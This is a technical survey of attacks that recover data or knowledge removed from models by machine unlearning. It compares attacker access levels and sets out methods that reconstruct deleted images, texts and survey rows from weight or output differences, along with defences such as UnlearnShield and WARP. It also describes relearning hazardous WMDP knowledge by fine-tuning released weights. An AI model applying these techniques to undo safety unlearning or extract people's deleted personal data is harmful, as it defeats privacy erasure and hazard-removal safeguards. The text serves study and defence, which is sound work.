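# What an Attacker Needs to Know to Recover Unlearned Knowledge from Closed-Source and Open-Source Models

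## Unlearning, recovery and the attacker's access

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. In a recovery attack, someone with access to the model tries to get back the data, labels or knowledge that the developer meant to remove. The attacker's success depends heavily on the kind of access they have. Having the model's files gives an attacker a large advantage over someone who can only type questions into a web page, and a copy of the model from before the unlearning helps further.

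### Why developers unlearn

The oldest reason for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask a company to erase their personal data. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) interpret that right as covering both the stored record and its influence on a trained model. Removing that influence is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training spreads the effect of each example across many of the model's internal numbers.

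Copyright is another reason for unlearning. *Position*, a paper on terminology by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), cites the lawsuits *Tremblay v. OpenAI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Safety is also a reason. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whichever documents it came from. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions that roughly measure such knowledge.

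Yoon and colleagues object to calling all of this "unlearning". They would reserve the word for removing a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a model that never had the data. Removing hazardous knowledge is a different task because someone must first decide whether the hazard includes only step-by-step bomb instructions or the chemistry as well. On their reading, WMDP measures whether a capability has declined, which is little evidence about the influence of particular documents. The objection seems right, though the broad usage is probably too settled to change. The distinction matters for judging attacks. If a developer promised to delete a patient's record, an attacker who learns only that the record was in the training data has already done damage. Learning the same about a virology paper is close to harmless if the promise was to remove know-how about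 viruses.

### The models and the data

Write $D$ for the whole training data. The *forget set* $D_f$ is the part whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is everything else. Three models matter, each with its own *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts:

- the *original model*, with weights $\theta_o$, which the developer trained on all of $D$;
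- the *unlearned model*, $\theta_u$, which results from applying an unlearning method to the original;
- the *retrained model*, $\theta_r$, which the developer trains from the start on $D_r$ alone. It is the reference for successful unlearning.

*Exact unlearning* means producing the retrained model, or something statistically identical to it. Training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two runs on the same data rarely give the same model. The definition that Yoon and colleagues use therefore compares distributions: the models that unlearning can produce must have the same distribution as the models that retraining can produce. *Approximate unlearning* adjusts $\theta_o$ directly and settles for being close,

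$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u), \mathcal{L}(\theta_r)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over possible models and $\tau$ is the tolerance. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what anyone can infer about a single record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models, that $\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta$, and the same with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ near zero, nobody who looks at a model can reliably tell which procedure produced it. Approximate methods for large language models usually come with no such bound, as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) points out, and researchers judge them by experiment.

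SISA, an exact unlearning method, avoids retraining everything by splitting the data into $k$ separate parts and training a sub-model on each. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-model whose part contains the item. Even this takes too much computation for large language models, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

These definitions compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, but they don't limit what someone can learn by comparing the retrained model with the original, which was trained on the forget set. Chen and colleagues attacked fully retrained models this way, and *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* studies data extraction after exact unlearning, which many researchers regard as the gold standard. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the usual definitions are also too strict, because they ignore the observer and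 what the observer knows about the system, and so impose worst-case demands that are often impractical to meet. A claim that unlearning worked is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

### Training terms that the attacks rely on

A few terms from ordinary model training come up in nearly every attack.

- The *architecture* $f$ is the arrangement of a model's layers and connections. The weights fill it in: $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$.
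- *Logits* are the raw scores in that output, one for each possible answer, $z = f(x;\theta)$. A standard formula turns them into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
- The *gradient* gives, for every weight, how fast the model's error would change if that weight rose slightly: $g = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(x;\theta), y)$. Here $\ell$ is the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the output is when the right answer is $y$.
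- The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets the size of each training step: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$.
- The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into steps: $\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Opt}(\theta_t, g_t, \eta)$. The formula in the previous line is the simplest such rule. Others keep a memory of earlier gradients, so the same data and learning rate can lead to different weights.
- *Fine-tuning* continues training from existing weights on new data $D'$: $\theta' = \mathrm{FT}(\theta, D')$.

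Much approximate unlearning is itself a short run of fine-tuning. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the typical objective, which the developer minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_f] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell].$$

The term $\ell_f$ penalises the model for still knowing the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of preserving performance on the rest of the data. In the crudest version, $\ell_f = -\ell$, which amounts to running training backwards on the forget set. The steps are small, so the unlearned weights end up near the original ones. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet et al., 2025) explains that the difference $\Delta\theta = \theta_u - \theta_o$ is then, to a first approximation, a combination of gradients from the forgotten and retained data. An attacker might care about these gradients because unlearning leaves a trace in the weights that depends on what the developer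 wanted the model to forget.

### Four things an attacker may want

"Recovering unlearned data" can mean several things. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes several privacy goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including inferring whether a record was in the training data and reconstructing the record itself. For unlearned models, it helps to separate four goals.

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has an item tries to tell whether it was in the training data. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, the attacker wants to know whether the item was in the original model's training data but not in the unlearned model's. This can be harmful on its own. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, learning that somebody's record was in the data reveals that person's diagnosis.

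*Label recovery* asks which class an item belonged to, and papers use the idea in two ways. For Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, the attacker has never seen the deleted item and wants to know which class it came from. For Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, the attacker holds the deleted images and wants the correct labels, which the unlearned model no longer gives. (They call their method a membership recall attack. The "membership" there is membership of a class, such as "cat", and has nothing to do with having been in the training set.)

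*Content recovery* means recovering the deleted item itself, such as the appearance of a photograph or the wording of a passage. *Restoring a capability* means making the model good at something again, such as answering questions about malware, and doesn't require recovering any particular training document.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong membership attack on a language model of 140 million parameters, trained on about 7 million texts with no unlearning involved. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. The paper then measured how likely the model was to produce the next 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) of each text when given the first 50. The model had no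 meaningful probability of producing any of the 713 continuations. For the most likely one, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. The result shows that a good membership score is not evidence of extractable content, but it covers only one small model and one way of prompting it, so the two risks may be related in other settings.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Chen and colleagues argue that a reconstructed image cannot establish membership, because reconstructions only roughly resemble the original and there is no agreed measure of how close they must be. A recovered label is even less specific, since it identifies only a class, not an item. For capabilities, Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must now remove them. It might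 become impossible to get any of the solutions from the model, while the model kept all the mathematical ability it gained from them.

Attackers can combine data extraction with membership inference. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) studies a procedure in which the attacker has a language model generate a large amount of text, then uses membership tests to pick out the pieces that are probably real training data. The tests only filter the generated text, so the attack still depends on the model producing that data.

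### What the attacker can reach

Access varies along at least four lines, and they are largely independent of each other.

Papers disagree most about which models an attacker can realistically reach. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can query both the original and the unlearned model, arguing that a user of an online service can save its answers before an update and compare them with the answers afterwards. Sui and colleagues consider access to the original impractical. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise treats an attacker with only the final model as the more realistic case. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance rules typically require the company to overwrite the original immediately, which supposedly rules out comparing the two models.

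That last claim is too strong. Taking a model offline stops new queries, but it doesn't erase answers an attacker has already saved or affect weights that people have already downloaded. Overwriting does mean that the attacker must ask the right questions before knowing what the developer will delete. That may be a small obstacle for an attacker interested in one particular person's record, but it looks like a large one for an attacker who wants to recover whatever gets deleted.

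Attackers also differ in the kind of access they have. A service may return only its top answer, a probability for every possible answer, or logits, and some attackers can also read the weights. Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the service revealed only its single highest probability, but failed when it revealed only the label. An attacker may also be able to train a model without being able to read its weights. Li and colleagues describe services that let customers fine-tune a model through an interface while the provider keeps the weights.

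The third is *data*. The label attack of Hu and colleagues assumes the attacker has none of the training data. Chen and colleagues assume a *shadow dataset*, the attacker's own collection, which may or may not resemble the real training data. The attacker uses it to train *shadow models*, which imitate how the target was trained and unlearned, and studies them to learn what a deletion looks like from outside. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), the attacker has a small part of the forget set. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) assumes full knowledge of the training data and the deleted samples. An auditor is more likely than an attacker to have this access, so results from that setting are best read as an upper limit on what an attacker could learn.

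Finally, an attacker may know the *training details*: the architecture, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and the unlearning method. With these, the attacker can build much more faithful shadow models. This knowledge is separate from access to the weights, since a company may publish its training recipe but keep the model private, or release the model but say little about how it was made.

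### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Security researchers usually reduce all of this to three classes of attacker. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), defines them for unlearning. A *white-box* attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training and unlearning algorithms, and the data. A *grey-box* attacker knows only some of these. A *black-box* attacker knows nothing about the model, including its architecture and weights, and cannot access or modify the training process.

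The white-box definition lists five things (architecture, weights, training algorithm, unlearning algorithm and data), and an attacker may have or lack each one, which gives 32 combinations. White-box covers one of these, black-box covers one or two, depending on whether an attacker with some of the data still qualifies, and grey-box has to cover the rest. NIST's examples of grey-box attackers include one who knows the architecture but not the weights and one who knows the weights but not the training data. These two attackers have little in common for the purposes of recovery. None of the survey's three definitions mentions whether the attacker has access to the original model, which may matter more than any of the five.

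In practice authors stretch the terms. Four papers describe attackers they call black-box:

- In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements*, the attacker queries the final unlearned model and nothing else.
- In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the attacker queries both models and owns a shadow dataset, but knows neither the architecture nor the unlearning method.
- Chen and colleagues also give their attacker both models and a shadow dataset. Liu and colleagues file this attack under black-box. Hu and colleagues, describing the same attack, list knowledge of the dataset, the model and the unlearning method among its requirements.
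- Maheri and colleagues let their black-box attacker know the unlearning algorithm, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of update steps.

"White-box" also means different things in different papers. The white-box attacker in *Dual-Space Smoothness* downloads the unlearned weights and has no access to the original model, while the one in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning* has both sets of weights and all the data. If an attack succeeds in one of these papers and fails in another, we can't tell from the shared label which difference was responsible.

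### Closed-source and open-source

Work on unlearning in language models often uses another pair of terms, *closed-source* and *open-source*, a distinction that goes back to the WMDP paper. In it, Li and colleagues set out two threat models, which state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the closed-source one, a provider unlearns the hazardous knowledge and then serves the model to customers, who see output tokens and logits. In the open-source one, the provider releases the weights, and anyone can fine-tune the model to bring the knowledge back. Li and colleagues designed their method for the closed-source case and acknowledged that it did not prevent relearning in the open-source one.

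Li and colleagues distinguish closed-source from open-source models by whether the provider serves the model or releases it. A year later, Sui and colleagues used the same two terms for image classifiers but defined them by what the attacker can do. The attacker can use a closed-source model but not train it, and can train an open-source model because its weights are available. The two definitions agree on most cases but differ on fine-tuning through an interface. Li and colleagues count this as something customers of a closed model may do. It fits neither of Sui and colleagues' categories well, because the customer can train the model but cannot see its weights.

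"Open-source" is also a loose borrowing from software, where it means that the source code is available under a licence that lets anyone study, change and redistribute it. A programmer can then rebuild the program from its source. In the unlearning literature, "open-source" means only that the attacker has the weights. The closest counterpart of source code would be the training data and the training program, and a released model may come with neither. Its licence may also forbid the fine-tuning an attacker plans, although this is unlikely to stop the attacker. Many papers prefer "open-weight" for these reasons.

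The terms "open-source" and "closed-source" also don't specify whether the attacker has the original model. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on public models such as Mistral-7B, whose original weights anyone can download, so a real attacker would use those instead of the unlearned version. The experiments therefore represent a case where the provider has released only the unlearned weights. The "open-source" attacker in this case has more control over the unlearned model than a paying customer does, but has no earlier version to compare it with. The table lists the access dimensions separately.

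| Dimension | Range, from weaker to stronger access | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Unlearned model only; original and unlearned models | Sui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Kind of access | Labels; probabilities or logits; weights | Label-only defence in Chen and colleagues; closed-source case in Li and colleagues; open-source case in Li and colleagues |
| Data | None; shadow dataset; part of the forget set; all training data | Hu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; *Dual-Space Smoothness*; *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning* |
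| Training details | None; unlearning method, optimiser and learning rate | *Revisiting Privacy Leakage*; Maheri and colleagues |

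## Comparing model weights before and after unlearning

An attacker who has the weights of both the original and the unlearned model can subtract one set from the other. Databases have long had a similar problem, since anyone who can look up a firm's total payroll the day before and the day after an employee leaves can work out that employee's salary. Subtracting two models gives millions of numbers instead of one, but with some work, an attacker can often reconstruct the unlearned photograph or sentence from them.

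### Why the weight difference carries the deleted data

The simplest case is approximate unlearning by a single training step run backwards on the deleted item, known as gradient ascent:

$$\theta_u = \theta_o + c\, g_f, \qquad c > 0.$$

Subtracting the original weights from the unlearned weights gives $\theta_u - \theta_o = c\,g_f$, where $g_f$ is the gradient for the deleted item and $c$ combines the learning rate and similar settings. The difference is therefore the gradient up to an unknown scale.

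A gradient may sound harmless, but it can contain a copy of the input. Take a layer that computes $z = Wx + b$ from an input $x$, and write $e = \partial \ell / \partial z$ for the loss's sensitivity to $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_W \ell = e\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = e.$$

Each row of the gradient for $W$ is the input multiplied by one entry of $e$, and the gradient for $b$ gives that entry. Dividing the row by the entry recovers $x$ and cancels the unknown scale. This shortcut works only if the first layer has this form and a single item was deleted. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across the image, so the attacker has to search for the input instead.

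### Recovering deleted images

Hu and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model and pays a cloud provider to run it. After a deletion the company uploads a new version, so the provider ends up with both sets of weights. It runs the service honestly but is curious about the deleted data. It has no training data and doesn't know which unlearning method the company used. (Customers of the service, who see only outputs, get a weaker attack that infers the deleted item's label.)

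The provider starts with a dummy image $x'$ and a label $y'$, and computes the gradient that this pair would produce in the original model, $g(x') = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f(x';\theta_o), y')$. It then adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$-\cos\big(g(x'),\, \theta_u - \theta_o\big) + \mu\, \mathrm{TV}(x'), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The cosine term rewards an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the weight difference. The total variation term, $\mathrm{TV}(x')$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\mu$ sets its importance. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs mostly have similar colours, so this term steers the search away from images that look like static but have a suitable gradient.

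Cosine similarity is useful here because the attacker doesn't know $c$. In the unlearning method that Hu and colleagues attack, $c = \eta m / b$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the number of epochs (passes through the training data) and $b$ the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For any positive $c$,

$$\cos(a, c\,b) = \frac{c\,\langle a, b\rangle}{\|a\|\; c\,\|b\|} = \cos(a,b),$$

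so none of these settings matters. This removes only a scale that all the weights share; an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight separately, changes the direction itself. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearnShield*, give another reason for using the cosine. The original model already fits the deleted item, so the item's gradient is close to zero, and matching sizes works badly.

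The sign of the weight difference matters because $\cos(a,-b) = -\cos(a,b)$. Hu and colleagues write the target as $\theta_o - \theta_u$, but their unlearning step adds the gradient, so this difference equals $-c\,g_f$. An attacker who followed the printed formula would look for an image whose gradient points in the opposite direction. The target should be $\theta_u - \theta_o$, as Xue and colleagues define it. The same order is right for retraining, because the original model took descent steps on the deleted item and the retrained model did not. The published reconstructions resemble the deleted images, so the error is presumably in the write-up and not in the experiments.

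Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the label. This isn't much of a restriction, because the attacker can try each label in turn or treat the label as another unknown in the search. The paper reports similar results with the second approach.

The team experimented on three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. They used a seven-layer convolutional network (ConvNet) for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-18, a larger standard network, for STL-10. They trained each model on 80% of the training images, which stood in for public data, and then fine-tuned it on the remaining 20%, which stood in for the company's private data. They then deleted one private image from the model, either with a single gradient step or by repeating the fine-tuning without that image.

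After the single gradient step, the attack produced images in which the main object was recognisable. It also worked on chest X-rays and on rows of a credit dataset. After retraining, it mostly failed. One epoch on the private CIFAR-10 images takes about 80 steps, and two runs that shuffle the images differently end up with different weights even on identical data. This random variation can easily be larger than the effect of one image.

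Retraining did leak recognisable images when the private set had only 4, 8 or 16 of them. Hu and colleagues put the usual failure down to randomness in training, and a tiny dataset removes much of it. If all $n$ images fit in one batch and training lasts one step, there is no order to shuffle, and a little algebra gives

$$\theta_r - \theta_o = \frac{\eta}{n}\big(g_f - \bar g_r\big),$$

where $\bar g_r$ is the average gradient of the retained images. The deleted image's gradient is then half of a two-term expression. For one set of eight images the paper gives detailed scores, and retraining looks about as leaky as approximate unlearning. The average pixel error was slightly lower after retraining (0.233 against 0.246). The average LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to a person, was slightly higher (0.339 against 0.319). The single best reconstruction came from retraining.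 Eight images are too few to rank the two methods, but they do suggest that retraining isn't a safe default for very small datasets.

Recovery got harder as fine-tuning increased from one epoch to three, especially after retraining. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer training adds randomness. With approximate unlearning, there is probably a second cause: the unlearning step adds back a gradient computed at the weights from before fine-tuning, while the attacker computes gradients at the weights from after it. Longer fine-tuning moves these two sets of weights further apart.

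Deleting more images at once also makes recovery harder. The attacker then sees only the sum of their gradients and must find a set of images that adds up to it. Errors in one image can offset errors in another, so many wrong sets fit about equally well. When the team deleted 128 CIFAR-10 images together, they could show five hand-picked, readable reconstructions, including one with a recognisable cat's eye.

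A single ascent step is also an easy target. Many current unlearning methods take many steps and train on retained data too, which gives $\theta_u - \theta_o \approx \eta(\alpha g_f - g_r)$, where $g_r$ comes from retained data and $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting. Maheri and colleagues designed an attack that tries to filter out $g_r$. The attacker computes gradients for a small sample of training data under both models and finds the main directions in which they lie. Retained data should produce much the same directions in both models, while the forgotten item's gradient should be prominent only in the original. The attack removes from the weight difference whatever lies along the unlearned model's main directions, keeps what lies along the original's, and searches for an image that matches the remainder. (The printed formula has a sign slip like the one in Hu and colleagues.)

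They tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with a ResNet-18 and the unlearning method NegGrad+. Across 100 deleted images, filtering improved the average LPIPS from 0.630 to 0.564, where lower means closer to the original. Hu and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as blurred. If that threshold carries over to ImageNet, the filtered images are still blurred on average, even though this attacker had 100 training examples and knew the label. The danger for methods that take many steps and use retained data is therefore lower than the clear pictures from single-step unlearning suggest.

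### Fully retrained linear models

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, attacked models that the developer had fully retrained, and recovered the deleted rows almost perfectly. Their main target was linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Linear regression has a single best solution for a given dataset, so any change in the weights after a deletion must come from the deleted row.

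Let each row of the data matrix $X$ be one person's features, with a constant 1 as the last feature, and let $Y$ hold the numbers to predict. Write $C = X^\top X + \rho I$, where $\rho$ is the regularisation strength, a setting that keeps coefficients small. Apart from scale and the regularisation term, $C$ is the data's (uncentred) covariance matrix. The original coefficients $\beta_o$ satisfy

$$C\beta_o = X^\top Y.$$

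Deleting a person with features $x$ and target $y$ takes $xx^\top$ out of $C$ and $xy$ out of the right-hand side, so the retrained coefficients $\beta_r$ satisfy

$$(C - xx^\top)\,\beta_r = X^\top Y - xy = C\beta_o - xy.$$

Rearranging gives

$$C(\beta_o - \beta_r) = (y - x^\top\beta_r)\,x.$$

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted person. So multiplying the change in the coefficients by $C$ gives the deleted row times a constant. The last feature is known to be 1, so dividing this result by its last entry removes the constant and leaves the deleted row.

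A small example shows how little this takes. Suppose the data are the points $(0,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,7)$, with no regularisation. The best line through all three has slope 1.75 and intercept −0.5. Without the third point it has slope 1 and intercept 0. Then

$$C(\beta_o - \beta_r) = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 6 \\ 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 12 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

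Dividing by the last entry gives $(4, 1)$, so the deleted point had $x = 4$. The last entry, 3, is how far the retrained line passes below the deleted point. The line's height at $x = 4$ is 4, so the point had $y = 4 + 3 = 7$. If the deleted point had been $(4, 4)$, removing it wouldn't have moved the line, and the attacker would have learned nothing.

The attacker doesn't have $C$, because computing it takes the private training data. Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public rows drawn from the same population. The estimate only needs to be proportional to $C$, since the division removes the scale. They used 2018 income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas, and split each dataset into a private and a public part. The reconstructions were nearly perfect even though the attacker ignored the regularisation.

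These models gave little reason to suspect that they had memorised people. They explained only about 30% of the variation in income, and a strong membership inference attack on a single model did little better than guessing. However, splitting one survey in two gives the attacker public data that match the private data about as well as possible. A real attacker might have to use a survey from another year or region.

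For other models there is no exact formula, but a standard approximation (one step of Newton's method) gives

$$\theta_r - \theta_o \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_f.$$

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, plays the role of $C$. This suggests another reason why Hu and colleagues had trouble with retrained networks. For a model trained to convergence, the weight difference is the gradient with its direction distorted by $H^{-1}$, but their attack compares it with undistorted gradients. Bertran and colleagues undo the distortion by multiplying the weight difference by a Hessian estimated from public data. They recovered recognisable images this way from simple classifiers, including some that first apply a fixed random transformation to the pixels. But for a support vector machine (another simple classifier) with such a transformation, the attack did no better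 than picking the public example whose prediction had changed most. For a deep network, the Hessian is too large to store in full, and the randomness of retraining is still a problem.

An attacker may not need public data. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) considers several clients who jointly maintain a linear classifier on top of a fixed network. A server keeps running totals equivalent to $X^\top X$ and $X^\top Y$, and sends every client the new classifier after each update. A malicious client submits changes whose content it knows, observes how the classifier changes, and solves for $C$, which is $X^\top X$ plus the regularisation term. With 512 features and ten classes, this takes at least 52 responses; in the tests, recovery always failed with 51 and always worked with 52. Doing this just before and just after another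 client's deletion gives two versions of $C$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown regularisation and leaves the deleted contribution.

In tests on high-precision classifiers, the client recovered the label of every deleted item. Rounding the classifiers to ordinary 32-bit precision sharply reduced recovery of single items. The attack also needs a period in which nobody else updates the model, and a busy service may never have one.

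Retraining can even expose the data of people who never asked for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an adversary who controls a very small number of data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions. A system could compute these tasks securely if nobody deleted anything. The result doesn't cover every learning task, but it rules out perfect retraining as a general privacy guarantee.

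### Recovering deleted text

The image attack doesn't transfer well to language models. Pixels can change by tiny amounts but words can't, and there is no class label to anchor the search. *TRACE* (2026) describes a different use of the two sets of weights. A language model stores one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and a training step normally computes a gradient only for the rows of tokens that occur in its batch. Comparing the rows before and after unlearning therefore gives a list of the tokens involved. (If the method also trains on retained text, the list presumably includes those tokens too.)

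The attacker then builds sentences from the list, one token at a time, and keeps the candidates with the best scores:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_u(s) - \mathrm{PPL}_o(s)}{\mathrm{PPL}_o(s)^{A}}.$$

$\mathrm{PPL}$ is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. A candidate $s$ scores well if the original model assigns it high probability and the unlearned model assigns it much lower probability. The exponent $A$ grows with the length of the text, so the search allows odd-looking openings but is stricter with longer candidates.

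In one test, the developer fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model, on question-and-answer texts and then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn eight of them. The attack recovered 95% of the deleted texts with every word in the right order. Ranking candidates by the original model's perplexity alone recovered 29%. When the developer deleted 128 texts at once, the full attack recovered 71%.

*TRACE* also includes a fairly clean test of what the weights contribute. In a version of the attack that uses both models' token probabilities but not their weights, the search has to cover the whole vocabulary. Without the weights, complete recoveries on TinyLlama, a smaller model, fell from 76% to 55%. The weights helped a good deal, but access to both models accounted for most of the success.

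Longer fine-tuning strengthened the text attack, which relies on how well the original model memorised the text. With access to the weights, the rate of complete recovery rose from 51% after four epochs to 84% after six. Longer fine-tuning had weakened the image attack because that attack needs a weight difference that closely resembles one gradient. All of these models were trained on a small dataset for several epochs, so the rates would probably be lower for a text that appeared only once among billions of others in the training data. Recovery also dropped substantially when the developer retrained the model instead of using approximate unlearning.

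### Defences and their costs

A developer can alter the unlearned model before handing it over, so that comparing its weights with the original's no longer reveals the deleted data. Hu and colleagues tried adding noise to the unlearning gradient, pruning the model (setting its least important weights to zero), and fine-tuning it on 100 more images. The table gives averages over 100 deleted CIFAR-10 images. Higher LPIPS means worse reconstructions, and accuracy is relative to the unlearned model without a defence.

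| Defence | Strength | LPIPS | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Noise | 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Noise | 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Pruning | 70% of weights | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pruning | 80% of weights | 0.48 | 83% |
| Pruning | 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | learning rate 0.0001 | 0.43 | 104% |
| Fine-tuning | learning rate 0.001 | 0.50 | 117% |
| Fine-tuning | learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
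| Fine-tuning | learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that all three defences work only by greatly reducing accuracy. That is fair for pruning and for noise, which never reached their 0.5 threshold, but it doesn't fit the fine-tuning results. At a learning rate of 0.005, fine-tuning blurred the images as much as pruning 90% of the weights did, and the model became more accurate.

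Fine-tuning was a weaker defence for language models. In *TRACE*, training the unlearned model on up to 500 retained texts reduced recovery only partly, because it lengthened the list of candidate tokens without closing the gap in perplexity. Adding enough noise roughly halved the reconstruction score but also weakened the unlearning. Dropping the smallest 99% of the gradient's entries barely hindered the attack and mostly cancelled the unlearning, leaving the model with a perplexity of about 2 on the texts it was supposed to forget, compared with 20 after normal unlearning.

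Xue and colleagues argue that such defences fail because they mainly change the size of the difference, while the attack uses its direction. Their defence, UnlearnShield, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the unlearned weights. Writing $\Delta = \theta_u - \theta_o$, it chooses $\delta$ to minimise

$$1 + \cos(\Delta, \Delta + \delta) + \lambda_1 \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|f(x;\theta_u) - f(x;\theta_u + \delta)\|.$$

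The cosine term turns the difference away from its true direction. The other two terms keep the perturbation small and preserve the model's output on the deleted item $x$, so that the perturbation doesn't undo the unlearning.

On CIFAR-10, UnlearnShield lowered the structural similarity between deleted and reconstructed images from 0.75 to 0.29, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%, and the computation took 0.4 seconds. Noise at the strength Xue and colleagues chose reduced the model to random guessing and still left a similarity of 0.47. However, the average LPIPS under UnlearnShield was 0.22, which Hu and colleagues would count as a clear reconstruction. The two papers' scores may not be comparable, but this result is a reason to look at the images before trusting either threshold.

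The defence may also be reversible. Its cosine term is lowest when the perturbed difference points opposite to the true one, so an attacker who suspected this could flip the sign. Aiming for a right angle would avoid the problem. Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence and matches images to the perturbed difference, and this attacker gained almost nothing. But the ordinary attacker also has only the perturbed weights, so this was not a much harder test. The experiments cover only images, mostly with one deletion at a time.

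Maheri and colleagues hide the gradient by moving the weights without changing the model's behaviour. In many networks, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive number and dividing all the weights out of it by the same number doesn't change the output. Their defence, WARP, can apply such multipliers at random during unlearning, so that most of the weight difference is unrelated to the deleted item. Against their own filtered attack on ImageNet, this raised the average LPIPS from 0.56 to 0.68, and the reconstructions showed little beyond the object's general class.

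Another version of WARP moves the weights in directions that hardly affect retained data, while shrinking the gradients of the forget set. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with NegGrad+ and by less than half a point with five other unlearning methods, and increased running time by 27% on average. Its protection varied by method. With BadTeacher, an attacker with both sets of weights could still pick out forgotten items with an AUC of 0.91, down from 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

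The random multipliers may be easier to undo than they appeared in tests by Maheri and colleagues. At the spread of multipliers used in their main experiments, an attacker who searched for the multipliers and the image together did no better than one who ignored the multipliers. But unlearning itself changes the weights very little, so dividing a first-layer neuron's incoming weights in the new model by those in the old one should give its multiplier almost exactly. The attacker could then work through the rest of the network layer by layer. If this works, multipliers alone offer little protection against someone who holds the original model.

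Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which developers usually achieve by adding noise during training. Adding noise only during unlearning is a poor substitute. When Maheri and colleagues tried this on ordinary networks, accuracy fell to 68% with enough noise to give real protection. With less noise, accuracy stayed at 80%, but a membership attack on the most memorised items scored 0.94, compared with 0.60 for WARP at the same accuracy. The formal guarantee for this kind of unlearning also requires a simpler type of model than a deep network. It requires noise throughout the original training too, so a developer would have to choose it before anyone had asked for a deletion.

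## Comparing model outputs before and after unlearning

Most people who use a model never see its weights, but they can ask the same question before and after an update and compare the answers. The *TRACE* experiments showed that this can be enough to recover many deleted texts. An attacker can use the answers to find out whether a developer deleted a given item, which class it came from, or how a deleted text continued. Each of these attacks needs the original model's answers, so the attacker must collect them or get a copy of the model before it becomes unavailable.

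### Detecting a deletion

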